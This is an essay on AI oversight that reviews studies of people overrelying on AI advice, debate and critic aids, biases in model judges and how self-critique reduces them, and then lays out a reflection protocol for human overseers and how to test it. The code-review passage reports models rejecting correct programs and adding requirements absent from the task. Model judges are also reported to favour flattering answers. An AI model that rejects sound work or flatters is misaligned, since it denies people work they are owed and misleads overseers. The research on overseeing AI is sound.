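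The worse Brier score follows from how people stated their confidence. Recchia and colleagues point out that the two groups were about equally accurate, but the group without the arguments was more confident in the model's answers, which were usually right. High confidence in a source that is usually right earns a good score on most questions. The invented example below shows how someone can answer more questions correctly and still get a worse score. Two people each answer 100 questions, and the model is right on 75.

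| | Trusting person | Doubtful person |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (75 questions) | Gives the right answer 90% | Gives the right answer 65% |
| Model wrong, person agrees with it | 20 questions, gives the right answer 20% | 15 questions, gives the right answer 35% |
| Model wrong, person disagrees with it | 5 questions, gives the right answer 60% | 10 questions, gives the right answer 60% |
| Answers right | 80 | 85 |
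| Mean squared error | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The doubtful person avoids five of the model's errors but loses a little on each of the 75 questions where the model was right. If the model had been right on only half of the questions and both people had behaved as before, the doubtful person would have scored better. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that their result may not hold in other conditions.

It is unclear whether the arguments helped people recognise the model's errors or only made them less sure of everything it told them. The researchers had predicted that people who read both arguments would be better at moving towards right answers and away from wrong ones, but they found no evidence of this (p = 0.48). But general doubt should also have made people reject more of the model's right answers, and the researchers did not observe this.

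Recchia and colleagues describe a study by Kenton and colleagues that used weak AI models to judge a stronger one. Judges that were shown both sides did better when the stronger model was wrong but worse when it was right.

The discussions suggest some of the ways people caught errors. In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model had earlier chosen the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or did both. The rest involved mistakes, prior knowledge or apparent luck.

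These participants talked to GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023. A newer model may contradict itself less often, and it can probably argue better for a wrong answer. In a study by Khan and colleagues, judges who heard from only one AI adviser agreed with it more often when it was a stronger model. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so the judges became less accurate. A newer model should improve the arguments on both sides, but the better argument won't necessarily be the true one. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which any such aid had helped human judges do better than they did with just a leading model's opinion and explanation.

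### Online research after seeing the answer

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants stated a probability, read an answer with reasoning from a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, and revised it. They then searched online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75 per cent of the questions.

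After searching, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later recruits, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues think participants became more confident in the answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word, but GPT-4's explanation also covered the words they shared. Someone who looked up the shared words might confirm that part of the explanation and still learn nothing about which translation was better.

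Another possible explanation is that the internet had little useful evidence on such specialised questions. The results of a separate group of ten people who worked without AI help count against this, because they were right 73 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main study and two did worse than nearly all of them, so a second group of ten could have had quite different results.

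Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as participants who received it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the others. Among the earlier recruits, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and a poor list can use up the 20 minutes a person would have spent on a better idea.

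An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people who worked with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions, people who had more than a brief exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mostly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's, a strategy that works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

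### Reading arguments or writing them

Participants in most of the earlier experiments had to write counterarguments, but those in the first study only had to read arguments. Reading them helps people who know too little to think of a good objection, such as the medical students who gained nothing from guided reflection.

But if the model under review writes both arguments, its mistakes may appear in both. For example, both could rely on the same false statement about contract law.

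People who see a model argue well for two incompatible answers may also conclude that it can make anything sound plausible, and trust it less on every question. This would explain why participants deferred less without becoming reliably better at telling when the model was right. Writing their own objections need not have this effect, since people don't learn from it that the model will argue for either side. The study had no group that wrote its own arguments, so it can't show whether those work better than the model's.

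### Answering before seeing the advice

A simpler aid is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups this approach with methods that lead people to consider the evidence for themselves, rather than with methods that tell them more about the AI, such as how certain it is.

Telling people more about the AI has had mixed results. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), explaining the AI's recommendation does not reduce overreliance by itself and can increase it by making people trust the AI more. Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people rely less on an AI when checking its recommendation takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. A quotation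 with a page number is easier for an overseer to check than a paragraph of reasoning.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs for making people think before they accepted advice. People had to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

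In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and considered it less useful. They did not take longer over the task. The drawback was that they turned down some good advice, much as people who read both arguments in the first study gave less credit to the model's right answers.

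Participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues also answered first, and they still deferred to the AI. The studies had no comparison group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether it helped.

Recording a first answer has another use, which is to show how much the advice changed it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common measure called the weight of advice:

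weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an overseer gives an answer 60 points, sees that an AI judge gave it 90, and settles on 75, they have moved 15 of the 30 points toward the judge, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the overseer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. People can rely on an AI too little as well as too much, so an employer needs to compare the weight when the advice was right with the weight when it was wrong.

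### Supplying a critic

A second AI system can also point out faults in an AI's answer. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic model to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Each false report takes time to check, and a reviewer who doesn't check it may reject good code.

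A critic that points out specific faults gives a person something to check. The list of research questions in the second study by Recchia and colleagues left people to find the faults themselves, which may be one reason the list failed.

### Biases in models that judge answers

Developers often use models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that these models favoured several superficial features more than people did. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 per cent. They chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of cases.

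Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and similar formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two human raters. Three models favoured longer answers and one, Claude Sonnet 4, leaned towards shorter ones. Position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or last, was negligible in all five.

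*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges for 12 biases and reported that even strong ones remained highly susceptible to several.

Simply letting a model think for longer helps in some conditions. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict were more robust against every bias tested. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found a weaker benefit in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. When falsely told that most people favoured the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 73 to 37 per cent accuracy on one set of human preferences. On factual questions, reasoning models resisted the claim better than other models. A model can work out the answer when a question has a definite one, but it has less information to reason from when it must predict which of two replies people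 preferred.

Even the appearance of reflection influenced some models. When the researchers inserted between two answers a phrase in which the writer pauses to think, DeepSeek models became more likely to prefer the second answer.

### Asking a model to check itself

Wang and colleagues also tested instructions that resemble a reflection protocol. In one, they told the judge to check whether it was biased and, if so, to adjust its reasoning. In another, they warned it about particular biases, for instance by telling it to form its own judgment before considering popular opinion. The table gives the average accuracy of five models. The misleading cue was a false claim that a majority or an expert supported a wrong answer.

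| Cue and task | No cue | Cue | Cue and self-check | Cue and specific warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, human preferences | 64% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Majority, chemistry questions | 50% | 50% | 58% | 48% |
| Expert, human preferences | 65% | 64% | 65% | 66% |
| Expert, chemistry questions | 55% | 39% | 55% | 53% |

In the first row, the self-check recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the majority's supposed opinion, and in the last row it recovered all of the accuracy lost to the expert's supposed opinion. In the third row, there was almost no bias to remove. In the second row, the cue did not lower accuracy on average, but the self-check still raised it, so part of its benefit may come from more careful work on the question. The results also vary between sets of runs, as the first column shows, with the same chemistry test giving 50 per cent in one set and 55 per cent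 in another.

Neither instruction did much about position bias; average accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points. Some models did worse with the self-check. For example, it was followed by a drop in GPT-4o's accuracy from 72 to 66 per cent on the human preference data that included an expert's supposed opinion.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran similar tests on newer models. They either warned the judge about a bias beforehand or asked it to critique its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. They also tried a general critique that did not name the bias. The table shows the percentage of verdicts Claude Opus 4.6 got right on 500 pairs of answers for each bias. For order bias, it shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

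| Bias towards | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Critique naming the bias | General critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 94.8 |
| The answer shown first | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Majority opinion | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Supposed authorities | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
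| Elaborate formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 |

Across three models and seven biases, the critique that named the bias improved the results in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts became slightly more dependent on the order of the answers. The largest gain was for Gemma 4, a smaller model, whose accuracy on pairs of answers of different lengths rose from 76.4 to 91.6 per cent. Warnings improved only 13 of the 21 results, and 7 got slightly worse, including those for formatting in all three models.

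A difference of about one point in the table may be chance. In other runs of the same critique, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 91.2 and 92.6 per cent of pairs.

Yin and colleagues consider the general critique nearly as effective as the specific one, which is true for biases related to order and tone. But the general critique achieved less than half of the specific critique's gain against bias from supposed authorities, and less than a fifth of its gain against length bias. A protocol for a model judge should therefore name the likely biases.

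The researchers also tested whether the judge favored its first verdict because it had produced that verdict itself. Telling the judge that the verdict came from another model made almost no difference.

### Why the critique missed most errors about authority

Other researchers, including Huang and colleagues, have argued that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Yin and colleagues reply that bias is a different problem, because the model can already judge fairly and only needs a reminder. The gains they report support this argument, but their results for supposed authorities show that it has a limit.

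With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a false answer with invented citations in 106 of these 500 pairs. The critique corrected 28 of these errors, and the warning corrected 62. Typically the model recognised during its critique that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. It resembled the volunteers in *Reasons for Confidence* who rated an objection as strong without becoming less confident. It might work better to ask whether the chosen answer is true rather than whether the verdict was biased.

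The critique did not turn any correct verdict about authority into a wrong one, but the warning apparently did so about three times. Its 62 corrections should have raised the number of correct verdicts from 394 to 456, but the reported accuracy corresponds to 453.

That is a small loss, but this test could hardly have revealed a large one. In every pair, the wrong answer had impressive citations and the right one had none, so a judge who simply distrusted citations would have done very well. To detect overcorrection, the researchers would also need pairs in which the right answer had the citations. Their tests of confident wording and formatting have the same weakness.

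### Correct answers that a careful judge rejects

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met a written requirement. They used both correct and faulty programs, so they could count faulty programs accepted and correct ones rejected. Under one prompt, the models had only to answer yes or no. Under a longer one, a model that answered no was also told to explain the fault and supply a corrected program. The table shows the results for one set of 164 tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one.

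| Model | Correct programs rejected, short prompt | Correct programs rejected, long prompt | Faulty programs accepted, short prompt | Faulty programs accepted, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

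All five models rejected more correct programs with the longer prompt. GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs and accepted 4 fewer faulty ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common faulty programs are and how much harm each kind of error does.

The longer prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the models probably did not reject these programs because of faults they found while writing the explanation. The request for a correction may have hinted that the program needed one, just as asking people why a number is wrong may suggest that it is. When the models explained their false rejections, they most often claimed that the program's logic was wrong, frequently without a testable example. In 14 per cent of cases, they had added a requirement that was not in the task.

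The form of the question may explain why these results look so much worse than those of Yin and colleagues. General suspicion does limited damage when a judge has to choose between two answers, because the judge can't reject both, but a judge who has to accept or reject a single program can turn every vague doubt into a rejection. None of these experiments used the classic instruction to list reasons why one's verdict may be wrong, which would at least require a judge who rejected a program to argue for accepting it.

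Jin and Chen suggest running both the original program and the model's corrected version through the same tests. If the original passes, the supposed fault probably doesn't exist. Overseers can check objections to other kinds of answer in a similar way. If a judge marks down a summary for leaving out a study's main limitation, the overseer can look for that limitation in the study before accepting the lower score.

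## How to write a reflection protocol and test it

Overseers often have to choose the better of two AI answers to the same question. The protocol below is for that task and targets length bias, a preference for the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. An employer should first confirm that its overseers have this bias.

> People often prefer the longer of two answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Here the second answer is longer, but it may still be better. (1) Which answer is more accurate? State how likely you are to be right, from 50 to 100 per cent. (2) Suppose your choice is wrong. Quote the claim in your chosen answer that is most likely to be false, or name the most important thing it leaves out. Check this against a source and copy the passage that settles it. If you have no serious candidate after five minutes, write "none found". (3) Check how the other answer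 deals with the same point. (4) Choose again, and state how likely you are to be right. If the source confirms a serious fault in your first choice, we will use your second judgment. Otherwise, we will average your two judgments.

### Why each step is there

The form names the bias because model judges corrected themselves more consistently when a critique named it. It also points out which answer is longer, because people may not notice such features themselves. In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, only 30 per cent of participants could tell which side had used a manipulative style. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other participants. Careful readers may have been better at both spotting the style and judging the debate, so this doesn't prove that pointing out the style would help.

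The overseer records a first judgment because radiologists who recorded one deferred less to an AI's advice. The record also lets the employer compare the first judgment with the final one.

Step 2 requires only a reason against the overseer's own choice. This was the only short request that improved calibration in *Reasons for Confidence*. The closest precedent in ordinary work may be a study by Nagtegaal and others, described by Fasolo and colleagues, in which "consider the opposite" corrected anchoring in evaluations of employees' performance. The overseer has to quote a claim and check it because a vague objection is easy to write and easy to ignore. Liu and colleagues found that participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others, although this too is only a correlation.

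Step 3 comes from deliberate reflection in medicine, where doctors check a rival diagnosis against the same findings. Without this step, an overseer could reject an answer for a fault that the other answer shares.

The form needs a rule for combining the judgments because people and models sometimes recognise a serious objection and then keep their verdict anyway. Suppose an overseer first gives the second answer an 80 per cent chance of being more accurate, and later a 40 per cent chance. If the overseer has found no new evidence, these are two estimates from the same knowledge, and averaging them is sensible:

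(80 + 40) / 2 = 60 per cent

But if a source has shown that the second answer's main claim is false, averaging the two judgments would still favour that answer, so the second judgment should replace the first.

A protocol needs different rules for different biases. To counter order bias in model judges, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) has the model compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and counts a win only if the verdicts agree. This can leave many pairs undecided. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in five languages and found that, in the English comparisons, verdicts agreed across the two orders only 60 per cent of the time. A human overseer would remember the first comparison, so an employer should give the reversed pair to a second overseer.

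Each step has some support, but nobody has tested this combination. Fasolo and colleagues mention a study in which training did not have the desired effect when researchers combined it with a change to the decision's structure. The employer therefore has to test the form as a whole.

### Pushing the bias in both directions

The test needs pairs in which one answer is known to be more accurate. Its designer makes two versions of each pair, adding empty text to the right answer in one and to the wrong answer in the other. Each overseer sees only one version. The influence of length is then:

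length bias = (accuracy when the right answer is longer − accuracy when the wrong answer is longer) / 2

The following figures are invented.

| | Right answer longer | Wrong answer longer | Length bias (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 85% | 65% | +10 | 75% |
| General distrust of long answers | 65% | 85% | −10 | 75% |
| Real correction | 81% | 79% | +1 | 80% |

If the longer answer were wrong in every test case, a protocol that made the judge distrust all longer answers would look best. Several of the tests by Yin and colleagues had this weakness. Liu and colleagues had two AI debaters argue over who was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. They avoided the weakness by applying each manipulative style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect.

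An anchor can also bias judgments upward or downward. The designer shows some overseers a colleague's score that is too high and others one that is too low, then calculates the anchoring index for each group.

Other features should stay the same while length changes. Likewise, when *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested biases other than length, it left out pairs whose answers differed greatly in length. The order of the answers is especially important. Participants in the debate experiment were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so part of this difference may be because some stories were easier. The designer should therefore show every pair in both orders, to different overseers.

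### Comparison groups and test cases

The designer should assign overseers at random to four groups:

- The first group uses the ordinary form.
- The second uses the ordinary form with an added instruction to be fair and unbiased.
- The third spends as long on each pair as the protocol takes and has access to the same sources, but receives no steps to follow.
- The fourth uses the protocol.

Comparing the protocol group with the group told to be fair shows whether people are only trying to please, as in the experiments by Lord and colleagues. If the group given equal time does as well as the protocol group, the employer can drop the form and give overseers more time.

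To detect overcorrection, the trial must include many pairs that overseers usually judge correctly at first. It should also include kinds of problem that did not appear in the instructions or practice. If overseers practised on summaries, for example, some of the test pairs could be computer programs or medical advice.

A delayed test should come without warning. Some weeks after training, the designer can mix pairs with known answers into the ordinary workload, much as Sellier and colleagues hid the link between their game and the racing case. Only half of the overseers trained on the protocol should have the form during this test. Comparing the two halves shows whether overseers have learned a habit or need the prompt each time.

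Such a trial must be large. From 369 verdicts, Liu and colleagues estimated the influence of style at 8.6 points, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a protocol had halved the overall effect, a trial with the same precision per verdict would need roughly 2,600 verdicts in each of two groups. Each overseer can judge many pairs, which reduces the number of people needed. But one person's verdicts tend to resemble one another, so a hundred verdicts from one overseer provide less information about overseers in general than one verdict from each of a hundred overseers.

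### What changes when people repeat the work

An overseer who fills in the form thoughtfully at first may be doing it mechanically by the second month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They propose measuring four effects. A written protocol is a different kind of aid, but the same measures apply, as in this invented example from the eighth week of a trial.

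| Overseers | Correct choices in week eight |
|---|---|
| Have never used the protocol | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it since the first week | 73% |
| Used it until last week, then stopped | 71% |

immediate effect = 78 − 70 = +8 points

habituation effect = 73 − 78 = −5 points

overall effect = 73 − 70 = +3 points

effect after removal = 71 − 70 = +1 point

The overall effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An employer who knew only that the overall gain was 3 points might rewrite the protocol's questions, although they work well until people get used to them. Using the form on fewer answers might work better. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing users, because the figures don't show why a benefit fades. The last line suggests that overseers in this example learned little that they could use without the form.

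Measuring all four effects requires some overseers to use the protocol throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. With eight weekly periods, this makes 16 schedules, so the trial needs at least 16 overseers, and many more for precise results. Overseers who start or stop partway through contribute less to the estimate of the overall effect. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest that a small trial may do better to assign each person to use the aid always or never.

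A test needs fewer overseers if each one uses the form for a random half of the answers. But what overseers learn from the form, or their irritation with it, can affect how they judge the other half. The comparison would then give a biased estimate of the effect of using the form every time. A similar problem arises between separate groups if overseers who use the form discuss it with those who don't.

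### When the protocol pays

A protocol can reduce a bias and still lower the number of correct decisions. The calculation below uses hypothetical figures for overseers who approve or reject single answers. Suppose that with the protocol they catch 20 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but also reject 5 points more of the right ones. The change in the share of correct decisions is:

net change = 20 × share of answers that are wrong − 5 × share that are right

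If 25 per cent of answers are wrong:

20 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.75 = +1.25 points

If 10 per cent are wrong:

20 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.90 = −2.5 points

The gain and the loss are equal when:

share wrong = 5 / (20 + 5) = 20 per cent

The protocol therefore helps overall only when more than 20 per cent of answers are wrong. The same calculation applies to a choice between two answers, using right and wrong first choices instead of right and wrong answers.

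A trial with equal numbers of right and wrong answers would show a gain of 7.5 points, but that gain could disappear in ordinary work. The employer should therefore apply the two rates from the trial to the share of wrong answers that overseers actually see. That share will fall as the AI system improves, and a protocol that used to help may begin to do harm.

The same method makes earlier results easier to judge. In Jin and Chen's test of code review, the longer prompt raised the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected by 47 percentage points and the share of faulty programs it caught by 2.4 points. The longer prompt would have reduced the total number of errors only if more than 95 per cent of programs were faulty.

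These calculations treat both kinds of error as equally bad. If approving a wrong answer does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, each extra wrong answer caught counts four times, and the hypothetical protocol pays at a much lower rate of wrong answers:

share wrong = 5 / (4 × 20 + 5) ≈ 6 per cent

Another drawback is that the form takes up more of the overseers' time. An employer could also use it only where wrong answers are common, for instance on subjects that have done badly in earlier audits.

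### What "reliably" should mean

Someone who claims that a protocol reliably removes a bias should say, before the trial, what results would justify the claim. For the length-bias protocol, an employer might require all of the following:

- Overall accuracy is at least 2 points higher than in the group that had equal time.
- Length bias is smaller for at least nine in ten overseers, and on every main kind of problem.
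- The 95 per cent confidence interval for the remaining bias lies between −2 and +2 points.
- After eight weeks, at least 90 per cent of forms contain a specific objection that someone can check or a credible report that the overseer found none, and the other three results still hold.

The numbers are examples, and a stricter employer could choose others. But a statistically significant average reduction would not by itself meet these conditions. Suppose length bias falls from 10 points to 6, and the confidence interval for the reduction is 2 to 6 points. The protocol has almost certainly helped, but more than half of the bias remains.

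To claim that a bias is gone, the employer has to show that any remaining bias is too small to matter, which is why the third condition sets limits in advance. It isn't enough that the remaining bias is not statistically significant. If it is estimated at 1.5 points with an interval from −3 to 6, it could be zero, but it could also be 6 points. Small trials often produce such results.

Averages can also hide differences between problems. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models to compare answers to 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 17 questions, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it. Yet the paper reports significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions taken individually. Strong preferences in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. A count like this reflects position only if each pair appears in both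 orders. Otherwise, the judge may favour the first answer because it is better.

In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges favoured the first answer in every language, but to different degrees. When shown each pair of English answers in both orders, the judges chose whichever came first both times in 18.9 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second in 2.2 per cent. For Hindi, the figures were 12.3 and 5.8 per cent. A protocol tested only in Hindi may therefore leave much more bias in English.

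The spread across overseers is harder to measure, because each one supplies limited data. If an overseer who is right about 75 per cent of the time judges 50 pairs in which the right answer is longer and 50 in which the wrong answer is longer, the estimate of their length bias has a margin of error of more than 8 points. Some overseers will seem to get worse by chance alone. Whoever analyses the results has to estimate how much of the variation is real, and the employer may need several hundred pairs from anyone whose results look worrying.

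Finally, the analysis should include everyone assigned to the protocol, even those who left it blank. Leaving them out could make the protocol look better than it is, as it may have done in the experiment with Swedish judges. The result for the whole group reflects what happens when an employer introduces the form and some people ignore it.

### When there is no right answer

Many comparisons between answers depend on values. Suppose a woman asks an AI system what to do about her 84-year-old father, who drives badly and wants to keep his car. One answer advises her to report him to the licensing authority, and the other to keep trying to persuade him to stop driving. There is no agreed correct answer for this case. Fasolo and colleagues excluded experiments in which the best option depended on people's preferences, so the debiasing studies they reviewed provide little evidence about such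 cases.

An employer can still test whether the overseer's verdict changes when the answers swap places or one of them becomes longer. If it does, the verdict partly depends on something that should not matter. A verdict can fail this test even after reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave moral problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. A third replaces the push with a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor.

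When the diversion came first, 24 per cent of people gave it and the push the same moral rating, compared with 45 per cent when the push came first. People also chose between saving a fixed number of disaster victims for certain and taking a gamble that would save the same number on average. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the wording described how many would die, and 32 per cent when it described how many would be saved.

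Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants, chosen at random, to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, as well as other versions and descriptions of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on the boxcar problems as the other participants did, but the order and wording of the problems affected their answers just as much. Philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other people, even when they said they were experts on these problems.

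The instruction did change people's verdicts. Of those who received it, 39 per cent gave the same rating to diverting the boxcar and to killing the man directly, compared with 54 per cent of the others. The experiment doesn't show that this was progress, though someone who thinks the two acts differ morally might call it that. The reflective verdicts depended on the order of the cases as much as the quick ones did.

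This protocol was weak compared with the one above. It gave people no warning about the effect of order, had them give arguments on both sides and included only a short delay. A more specific protocol might do better, such as one in which overseers see the case under both descriptions and explain any difference between their verdicts.

It can also be hard to agree on which features are irrelevant. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the wording a legitimate reason to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when the problem came second, but it did not. They accept there may be other ways to defend the participants' answers as rational.

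### Is choosing a protocol a choice of values?

A judgment can pass the test and still be wrong. For example, an overseer who always prefers the answer that restricts people's freedom will give the same verdict whatever the order or length of the answers.

The employer could write two protocols for the question about the father. One might ask the overseer to list everyone who could be hurt and how badly, while the other might ask whose decision this is and what would justify overriding it. Overseers using the first might mostly favour reporting him, and those using the second might mostly favour persuasion. Both groups could be unaffected by order, length and tone, in which case the employer would have to choose a protocol for some other reason. That choice would decide which advice the AI system learns to give, so it is partly a choice between safety and independence, even if the employer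 thinks of it as quality control.

One reply appeals to idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Some philosophers hold that what people have reason to do depends on these preferences. In an example by Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what he believes is gin, but the glass contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, because he would not want to if he knew what it was. On this view, the right protocol is the one that brings overseers closest to their idealised preferences, and finding it is a technical problem.

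The reply is convincing for mistakes of fact. If the overseer believes the father has never had an accident when he has had three, nearly everyone will agree that a protocol that reveals this is better. But true information can also lead the same person to different conclusions. An overseer who spends a day with victims of road accidents may care more about safety afterwards, while one who spends it with old people who can no longer leave home may care more about independence. Spending a day with each group might not settle the matter, since the first day could affect how the overseer responds to the second. Critics of idealised preferences conclude that each of us has many possible ideal selves, who would disagree with one another.

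A defender can accept this and say that people must decide for themselves which ideal self to trust. The choice would then be personal but not arbitrary, because people can have reasons for it. In oversight, however, the employer usually chooses the protocol, and the results affect other people. A vote among those affected, or a trustee acting for them, would be fairer, but it would still be a choice about values. The employer also can't leave the decision to overseers who have already reflected. Each group may prefer the protocol it used because using it shaped what the group cares about.

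Another reply comes from reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed for moral philosophy. People start with their considered judgments about cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise the judgments or the principles until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted the starting judgments to come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have no stake in the result. An employer can arrange most of this without favouring either answer, for instance by giving overseers enough time and not paying them more for approvals.

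The method also suggests treating a protocol as provisional and revising it if it keeps producing verdicts that people reject after hearing the arguments. But the employer still has to decide some questions on which supporters of the method disagree, such as how much weight to give initial judgments. Catherine Elgin thinks that they deserve some presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul would allow people to abandon them completely. An employer who averages the first and second judgments gives them equal weight, and one who counts only the second gives the first no weight.

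Excluding judgments made with low confidence raises a similar problem. Rawls suggested leaving out judgments made with hesitation, and an employer might likewise ignore verdicts with a stated confidence below 60 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who still feels some attraction to equality but has little confidence in it. Leaving out this person's hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have changed their mind.

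Reaching reflective equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that a judgment is true. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes the method as an account of when people are justified in holding a view, not an account of truth. Two overseers may each bring their own judgments and principles into agreement and still give the woman opposite advice.

An employer can measure how much the choice of protocol affects verdicts. It would randomly assign overseers to one of two protocols that have both passed the tests for irrelevant features, and have them all judge the same pairs. It would then compare how often verdicts differ between the protocols with how often they differ among overseers using the same protocol. If the two rates are similar, the choice of protocol makes little difference. If verdicts differ much more between protocols, the employer should mark the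 pairs on which they differ as questions of value, and record who chose between the protocols and why.
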